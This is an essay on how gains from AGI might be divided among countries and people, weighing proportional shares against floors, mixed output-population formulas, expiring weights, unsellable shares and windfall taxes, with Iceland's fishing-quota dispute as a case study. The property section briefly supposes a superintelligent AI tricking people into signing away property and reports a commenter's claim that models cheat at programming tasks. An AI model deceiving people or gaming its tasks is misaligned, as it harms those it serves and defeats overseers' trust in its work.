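The July 2026 essay that objected to a lasting underclass in *AI 2040* makes a more ambitious argument against sufficiency. Extra luxuries benefit a person less and less, but extra years of life may keep their value. Living and thinking use energy, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. Someone who owned one galaxy would therefore live about a thousandth as long as someone who owned a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed when AGI arrived.

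If that is right, the proportional rule would make lifespans as unequal as wealth. By UBS's figures, the average dollar millionaire would receive about 2,100 times as much as the average adult with less than $10,000, and so might live about 2,100 times as long.

These lifespans would far exceed the age of the universe, which is about 1.4 × 10^10 years. A human body uses about 100 watts. Fusing the hydrogen in 100 billion stars like the Sun would release enough energy to power one body for more than 10^46 years. An owner with a thousandth of a galaxy that size would have enough for more than 10^43 years.

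The essay's claim holds only if owners can use their galaxies one after another, which may be impossible. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so galaxies beyond our small group will eventually be too far apart for anything to travel between them. An owner of a thousand scattered galaxies would have to gather their matter early, which would take a lot of resources, or use it where it is. Copies of the owner could live in all of them at once, but that would create more lives rather than make one life longer.

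Matter may not last long enough either. Experiments suggest that protons survive for more than about 10^34 years on average, but physicists don't know whether they decay at all. If they typically decay after 10^38 years, someone who owns one galaxy and someone who owns a thousand would lose most of their ordinary matter at around the same time, long before either had used up their energy at a rate of 100 watts. The richer owner could live more extravagantly until then, but couldn't live a thousand times longer.

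More energy would probably allow a being to have more thoughts, because accelerating expansion seems to set a minimum temperature for the universe, and therefore a minimum amount of energy for each thought. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that a being could have endlessly many thoughts on a finite supply of energy by thinking ever more slowly as the universe cooled. If he were right, nobody would need a second galaxy to live for ever, but he assumed that the universe would keep cooling towards absolute zero.

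The argument is therefore stronger for the total amount of life than for the length of any one life. Twice the resources could support roughly twice as many people for the same length of time. If a few owners held most of the universe and left it idle, or used it in ways that benefited nobody else, many people who could have lived never would. How bad that is depends on whether it matters to create more happy people, and philosophers disagree about that.

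The essay also argues, without relying on cosmology, that a high average income after AGI might not ensure that poor people can afford what they need to survive. People in rich countries still die because they can't afford medicine or a home, although their societies would have seemed unimaginably wealthy to earlier generations.

### Power and the people who hold it

Preserving each state's share of power raises a separate worry from preserving wealth, because it also helps to keep whoever controls the state in charge. For this reason, one critic of *AI 2040* objected in 2026 that a deal between the United States and China could guarantee a dictatorship part of the universe forever. If China's government could do whatever it liked with its portion of space, a single ruler might eventually have power over far more people than have ever lived.

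Dictatorships today are vulnerable because dictators grow old, soldiers refuse to fire on crowds, workers go on strike, and rival countries with better economies pull ahead. AI could remove the first three threats by providing longer lives, obedient robot soldiers and machines to replace the strikers. The proportional rule would remove the fourth. Soviet leaders turned to reform in the 1980s partly because their economy was falling behind. If a treaty had guaranteed the Soviet Union its 1980 share of all later world growth, its leaders would have had less reason to change anything.

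Excluding autocracies from the settlement would not remove the danger. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need people. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* adds that whoever can spend the most on running AI will have access to greater cognitive abilities than anyone else. If the United States refused to share power with China and won everything, the world would depend on American democracy surviving these pressures.

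Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They suggest that people no longer needed for production could keep some political power through their ability to cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses, though they hope this ability would be only enough to give people a say. One reader replies that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a government afraid of its citizens would have a reason to reduce their number. Both points seem right, and they make the threat of mass destruction a poor basis for democratic rights.

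A settlement could instead limit what rulers may do with their shares. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, one reader suggests adding a right to leave to the scenario's universal ban on slavery and torture. The reader would be surprised if dogmatic settlers kept their beliefs unchanged for more than a few thousand years. Another asks what would stop believers from telling their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and expects this to spread as people compete to show their devotion. The first reader agrees that some of this would happen, but thinks the most likely alternative to tolerating other people's values is an all-out struggle to control the future.

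Such limits would probably protect more people than giving autocracies a smaller share would. If China's government received 5% of space instead of 17%, it could still rule more people than live on Earth today. A reliable right to leave would help those people whatever the government's share. But somebody would have to enforce it against a government whose military power the settlement has deliberately preserved. The proportional rule doesn't provide for this, because it is based on what each party holds, regardless of how it treats people.

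### Whether property would survive at all

All of these worries assume that someone will still enforce today's claims after superintelligence arrives. *On Owning Galaxies* calls that assumption a failure of imagination. Property depends on power, and superintelligent AI would be more powerful than the courts and governments that protect property now. The Aztecs were rich but weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. An AI with its own goals would have little reason to honour entries in a government database. Even if it nominally respected contracts, it could probably trick people into signing their property away. An AI that cared about humanity might also see no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it was built.

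Alexander replies in the comments that companies train AI to follow a written specification rather than its own moral judgement. The specification requires it to obey the law, serve its users and defer to some kind of corporate board. If that works, the first superintelligences would take instructions from people who are already rich and powerful and would have little wish to overturn the system that made them so. Another commenter objects that current models cheat at programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't really absorbed their specifications.

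Even if the AI obeys, shareholders may not keep control. In the passage from *AI 2027*, every tycoon ranks below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". A different commenter compares that circle to the barbarian lords who replaced Rome's patricians. The AIs might also come to own most of the wealth. One of Trammell and Patel's readers expects the human share to fall to roughly zero because AIs will have better information than people about new kinds of capital.

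If property rights do collapse, neither the proportional rule nor equal shares can deliver anything to anyone, so the proportional rule can't make today's inequality permanent. Suppose there is only a 30% chance that people can still enforce their claims to a share. Governments choosing between the two rules should then compare what each would do in that case, because otherwise the choice makes no difference. Doubt about whether property rights will survive is therefore a reason to expect less from any agreement on shares and to worry more about who controls the AI systems, but entrenchment remains just as strong an objection to choosing the proportional rule.

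## Weaker versions: floors, mixed formulas and expiry dates

Governments that need the consent of today's powers but don't want to preserve today's ranking could soften the proportional rule. They could pay everyone a minimum before dividing the rest, give population some weight alongside output, let the weight on present holdings expire, or forbid people to sell what they receive. Most of these changes take something from the countries and people whose consent the rule was supposed to win, so the size of their loss matters a great deal.

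### A floor before the rest is divided

Suppose A and B set aside 200 of their gain of 900 and split it equally, then divide the other 700 in the ratio 4 to 1. A receives 660 and B receives 240, so they end with 740 and 260. A receives 60 less than under the proportional rule. If they had promised only that each would receive at least 100, B's proportional share of 180 would already have met the promise, and the floor would not have reduced A's share.

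Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of it gives every person on Earth $40,000 a year, plus very good healthcare. For their population figure of 7.6 billion, the payments total about $300 trillion, so world output has to be about $6 quadrillion. That is 75 times 2017 output at market exchange rates and nearly 50 times at purchasing power parity, or about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence.

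With today's 8.2 billion people and $118 trillion of output, the world economy would have to grow about 56-fold at market exchange rates. Suppose it does, every country pays 5% of its output into a common pool, and the pool pays each person the same amount. Americans get back less than a fifth of what their country pays, so the United States gives up a net 4.2% or so of its output. Its economy ends up about 53 times its present size instead of 56. China comes out almost even. Compared with the proportional rule alone, income is about a fifth higher in India and about 45% higher in the low-income countries.

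After so much growth, average income in the low-income countries would be about $80,000 a year even without the floor. The floor matters most to people who would fall well below that average. Someone who lives on $2 a day would have about $41,000 a year if her income grew 56-fold, and the floor would nearly double that. Someone who owned nothing on the reference date and then lost her job to AI would have only the floor.

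Promising a percentage of output is safer than promising a fixed sum. If the economy grows tenfold, paying everyone $40,000 a year takes 28% of world output, but if it grows by only 50%, the payments would exceed world output. Five per cent of output is affordable at any level of output. With 50% growth, it pays each person about $3 a day, which is still a lot to someone living on $2 a day.

Bostrom and colleagues defend the 5% by saying that the ten richest Americans already give away twice that proportion on average. But those donors choose their causes and can stop when they like. Foreign aid is a better comparison. Rich donor countries spent about a third of 1% of national income on it in 2024. A net payment of 4.2% would be more than ten times that share, although a country 53 times richer could bear it more easily.

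Their main argument relies only on very slight generosity. If a state became so rich that 0.1% of its GDP could give everyone in the world an excellent life, giving 0.1% rather than nothing would matter enormously, and the choice between 1% and 10% would matter much less. They call such slight generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. They would apply similar reasoning to power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives, so a settlement could guarantee everyone some basic rights before powerful parties divide the rest.

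Payments also have to continue after the people receiving them have nothing to bargain with. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) respond to the worry that a state will stop supporting citizens whose labour is worth little by pointing out that developed countries already pay large sums to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. That is reassuring within a country, but less so for payments from the United States to Malawians, who cannot vote in American elections as American pensioners can.

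Governments could reduce the danger by handing over capital at the start. Trammell and Ho note that a public fund with shares in a company receives dividends wherever the company moves. A world fund with 5% of the shares in AI companies would be harder to cut off than an annual grant from Congress, though courts in the companies' home countries would still have to protect it. But the fund would collect only 5% of those companies' profits, which could be far less than 5% of world output.

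### Mixing output and population

A mixed formula gives each country

share of gains = a × (share of world GDP) + (1 − a) × (share of world population).

The number a sets how much present output counts. At a = 1 the formula is the proportional rule, and at a = 0 every person counts equally. The table applies the formula to the GDP and population shares given earlier, with all figures in per cent.

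| | a = 1, market rates | a = 0.5, market rates | a = 1, PPP | a = 0.5, PPP | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.1 | 15.2 | 14.6 | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| China | 16.5 | 17.0 | 19.6 | 18.6 | 17.5 |
| India | 3.4 | 10.8 | 8.2 | 13.2 | 18.2 |
| Low-income developing countries | about 2 | about 11 | 4.5 | 12.3 | 20.0 |

A floor that pays everyone equally is a case of the same formula. If 5% of the gains are shared equally per person and the rest by GDP, then a, the weight on GDP, is 0.95. Negotiating the size of the floor is therefore the same as negotiating the value of a in a mixed formula.

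Lowering a reduces the shares of countries whose output per person is above the world average, now about $14,400 a year at market rates. China is just below that average, so its share hardly changes. When a falls from 1 to 0.5, the United States loses almost 11 percentage points, or $10.9 trillion out of every $100 trillion, while the poorest countries gain a great deal. An American's share falls from about 60 times that of someone in a low-income country to a little over six times.

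The European Central Bank provides a working precedent for a = 0.5. It divides its capital among the EU's national central banks by averaging each country's share of EU population and of EU output, and it recalculates the shares every five years. But a mixed formula is much easier to agree on when the two shares are nearly the same. Germany has about 19% of the EU's people and 24% of its output, so averaging lowers its share by only two or three points compared with using output alone.

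Whether the United States would accept 15.2% depends on how much growth it expects. In the IMF working paper's high-growth forecast, AI raises American output by 5.4% without any deal. The half-and-half formula would raise it by only about 2.3%, so the United States would refuse. If world output grew a thousandfold, the formula would make the country about 580 times richer. Assuming each doubling is worth the same, that is 92% of the benefit it would get from the proportional rule. Dividing everything by population would give it about 74%, so the first half of the concession would give up much less of the benefit than the second half.

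Rivalry with China sets a tighter limit on a, because at market rates the United States receives more than China only if a is above 0.58. At PPP, China receives more whatever a is. An American negotiator who cared mainly about staying ahead would therefore insist on market rates and a weight of perhaps 0.6 or 0.7. Even at 0.7, low-income countries would receive about 7% of the gains instead of 2%.

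Population may also become easier to inflate than GDP. Bostrom and colleagues warn that digital minds could copy themselves very quickly and outvote humans if each copy had a vote. A government paid per head would have a reason to create digital citizens. Negotiators could count only the people alive on a fixed date, but that would leave out anyone born later. They could also treat all copies of one mind as a single claimant, but they would then need a way to tell a copy from a child raised to agree with its parents.

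### Weights that decline and later rounds

A settlement could begin close to the proportional rule and gradually move away from it, as Bovens recommends for emission rights. Suppose GDP's weight in the formula starts at 100% and falls by five percentage points a year, reaching zero after 20 years. If AI's gains were the same every year, the United States would receive 15.7% of the 20-year total. If the gains grew by 30% a year, it would receive only 8.9%, because most of the money would arrive when GDP counted for little.

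Existing powers that expect rapid growth should therefore care more about how fast the weight falls than about where it starts. They might ask to tie the weight to the amount already paid out, so that a sudden boom wouldn't use up their advantage in a few years. Poor countries would have the opposite interest, since fast AI development could turn what looks like a slow concession into a quick one.

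Governments could hold back most of the resources in space. The AI Futures Project would release them in stages over centuries. Governments could also allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell of 1,000 light-years to a later competition or civic process. Because the Milky Way is a fairly flat disc, the second shell would hold roughly three times as many stars as the first, and the third roughly five times as many. Even if today's rich countries received the whole first shell, they would have only a small part of the eventual total.

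This works only if nobody claims the later shells early. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that a treaty, or precedents set by leading countries, could restrict claims on space resources. The restrictions might ban owning or using certain types or quantities of resources, or require other governments' approval first. The burden would fall on today's space powers, which would give up the chance to claim resources before anyone else could reach them.

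### Fishing quotas in Iceland

In 1984 Iceland limited its catches of cod and other species and gave boats quotas based on what they had caught in the previous three years. A 1990 law made the quotas indefinite and let holders sell or lease them, though the same law calls the fish stocks the common property of the Icelandic nation.

Erlingur Sveinn Haraldsson and Örn Snævar Sveinsson had a boat and a fishing permit but no quota. The authorities refused to give them any, and they could fish legally only by leasing quota from people who had it, at prices they considered ruinous. In 2001 they announced that they would fish without a quota to get a court ruling. A district court fined them a million krónur each, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2003.

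They then complained to the Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights for the UN. In October 2007 the Committee found, by 12 votes to 6, that Iceland had violated the Covenant's ban on discrimination (Article 26). It accepted that Iceland had good reason to protect its fish, and that every quota system favours some people over others. It also accepted that past catch may have been a reasonable basis for quotas as a temporary measure.

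The Committee objected that Iceland had later made the advantage permanent, turning a right to use public property into something close to private property. When the original holders stopped fishing, they could sell or lease their quotas at market prices. A fairer system might have returned the quotas to the state for others to apply for. The Committee's finding applied only to this design, not to grandfathering in general.

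The dissenters thought Iceland had struck a reasonable balance. Lasting, tradable quotas helped fishing companies plan ahead, and by then many holders had bought their quotas from the original recipients. Yuji Iwasawa, one of the six, argued that states should have wide discretion over economic regulation, and more than over restrictions on freedoms such as speech.

Icelandic judges had disagreed among themselves too. According to the Government of Iceland's *Fifth periodic report of States parties* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that the law's rules for allocating fishing permits violated the constitutional principle of equality. Parliament then opened permits to more boats, but a permit was worth little without a quota, and in 2000 the Court upheld the quotas. In *From Natural Resources to Human Rights*, Gylfason blames the adverse rulings mainly on Iceland not following the advice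 of Per Magnus Wijkman, a foreign observer who recommended in 1975 that it regulate its fisheries by price. If the state had charged for access from the beginning, past catch would not have been a source of private fortunes.

The Committee asked Iceland to compensate the two men and review its system. Its decisions aren't binding, but IceNews reported that the fisheries minister was taking this one seriously. The government refused compensation because everyone in a similar position might then claim it, according to the summary of its reply in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Follow-up Jurisprudence* (2008). The government also said that overturning the system would have a profound effect on the economy, and that taking quotas back might require paying the holders. It conceded that it might be able to rely on a clause in the 1990 law which expressly states that quotas create no right of ownership.

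At a meeting in July 2008, the Committee's members disagreed about what it had asked for. Ivan Shearer recalled that it had called for radical changes, while Michael O'Flaherty said it had requested only a review and hadn't specified how large the reform should be. The Supreme Court had already refused to reopen the fishermen's case. In February 2009, after the banking collapse had brought down the government, a new minister asked for more time.

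Iceland kept the transferable quotas, but from 2009 it let small boats fish near the coast in summer without a quota, and in 2012 it raised the fees that quota holders pay.

An Icelander quoted by Inter Press Service thought the decision might affect other quota systems, perhaps including those for greenhouse gas emissions. The decision would have little direct effect on a treaty dividing AI gains, because the Covenant protects individuals rather than states. A government that divided its own share among citizens according to their wealth would be more open to challenge under the Covenant. But individuals couldn't complain to the Committee about the United States or China, since neither has accepted its power to hear such cases.

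### Why anyone would let a privilege lapse

Permanent rights are hard to take back because later owners pay a price that assumes the rights will last. Suppose a quota earns 10 a year and investors want a 5% return. It sells for 200 if it is permanent, but for about 125 if everyone knows it will end after 20 years. The lower price already accounts for the expiry, so the buyer has no complaint when the quota ends. If the government unexpectedly abolishes a permanent quota in year 20, a buyer who paid 200 loses the whole amount. A settlement on AI gains should therefore state its expiry date before anyone can sell a share or borrow against it.

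Patents expire in this way after about 20 years, and other firms prepare to enter the market on the day protection ends. Makers of generic drugs have a lot of money at stake in patents ending on time. Longer copyright terms face less effective opposition, because no industry depends as heavily on old works losing protection. In 1998, shortly before many works from the 1920s would have entered the public domain in the United States, Congress extended most copyright terms by 20 years.

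Beneficiaries might accept an expiry date because the loss is years away. At a 5% discount rate, a dollar due in 20 years is worth 38 cents today, and the politicians who sign will have retired by then. The delay makes the promise easier to obtain, but also easier for their successors to break. The party with the larger share will have had 20 years to build up its economy and army, so forcing it to comply may be much harder than at the start.

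Automatic expiry helps somewhat. The United States lost its majority in Intelsat under rules its partners had negotiated in advance, while shifts in IMF quotas need the consent of the countries that would lose from them. A treaty could require a new agreement to extend the privilege, so that delay would favour the poorer countries. A government with overwhelming military power could still ignore the expiry date, though.

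### Shares that nobody may sell

Equal shares can quickly become unequal if people are allowed to sell them. From October 1992 the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which could buy shares in state companies. Prices rose more than twentyfold that year. Many people needed cash and few could tell what a share in a Soviet factory was worth, so large numbers sold their vouchers cheaply or handed them to investment funds that later collapsed. Managers and a small group of financiers ended up controlling much of Russian industry.

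The vouchers were only partly to blame. Workers and managers could also buy controlling stakes in their own firms on favourable terms. Some of the largest fortunes came from a separate scheme in 1995, when the government pledged shares in oil and metals companies to banks in return for loans. A ban on selling vouchers wouldn't have prevented either. Czechoslovakia registered its vouchers to named people who couldn't sell them, but most Czechs entrusted theirs to investment funds, and some fund managers looted the companies they came to control.

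A stricter design would make the shares inalienable, so owners could not sell them, borrow against them, or lease them out for very long periods. The United States did something similar in 1971, when Congress settled Alaska Native land claims by giving land and money to companies owned by Alaska Natives. It barred shareholders from selling for 20 years, and before the ban ended, Congress extended it for any company whose shareholders didn't vote to lift it. The companies are still Native-owned, but children born after the law passed received no shares unless relatives gave or left them some or the company voted to issue more.

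Such a ban prevents some trades that would help both sides. Suppose B values its claim on space at 50 and A values it at 200. If A bought it for 100, B would gain 50 and A would gain 100, so the ban costs them a total of 150. Allowing short leases, or sales of a single year's output, would recover part of that loss and let B keep the claim.

Trammell and Ho give two reasons to restrict sales that seem relevant here. People who have always lived on wages may save too little once they depend on capital. Concentrated ownership may harm people who took no part in the sale, since someone who owned enough self-replicating drones could dominate politics. The second reason applies even if every seller is well informed and gets a good price, so it is a better answer to the objection that such restrictions are paternalistic.

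Powerful governments may find a ban on selling shares easier to accept than a population-based formula, because it takes nothing they already have. The ban would hurt people who want cash now and wealthy investors who hoped to buy. Those investors could be a problem, since the rich may accept an equal handout partly because they expect to buy up the shares afterwards.

A ban on sales also has to be paired with fairly equal shares. If A receives 80% and B receives 20%, and neither may sell, B can never buy a larger share, no matter how hard it works or how badly A manages its own. Banning sales under the proportional rule would make entrenchment worse.

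### Taxing very large gains

Governments could instead let people keep, buy and sell whatever they like and tax the largest gains. Suppose they charge an extra 10% on any gain above $1 trillion. An investor whose shares rise by $10 trillion pays $900 billion and keeps $9.1 trillion. This tax needs no reference date and no agreement about how to measure a country's present position, and only people who have gained from AI pay it.

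*Dos Capital* lists little progressive redistribution in the long run among the assumptions behind the forecast that inequality will grow without limit. A high enough tax would make that assumption false, but a 10% surcharge would do little by itself. Its $900 billion, divided among 8.2 billion people, would be a one-time payment of about $110 each. Giving everyone $40,000 would take $328 trillion every year, so governments would need either much higher rates or many more gains as large as the one taxed.

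Companies should find such a tax easiest to accept before they know who will win. If a company has a 10% chance of gaining $10 trillion, the surcharge costs it $90 billion on average, out of an expected gain of $1 trillion. The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is based on the same logic but doesn't involve a tax. AI companies would sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits reached an extraordinary share of world output.

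A tax is also easier to change than a treaty on fixed shares. Voters can raise it if inequality grows faster than they expected, but rich people can lobby to lower it. Because the revenue would go mainly to the winners' countries, poorer countries would still have to negotiate for a share.
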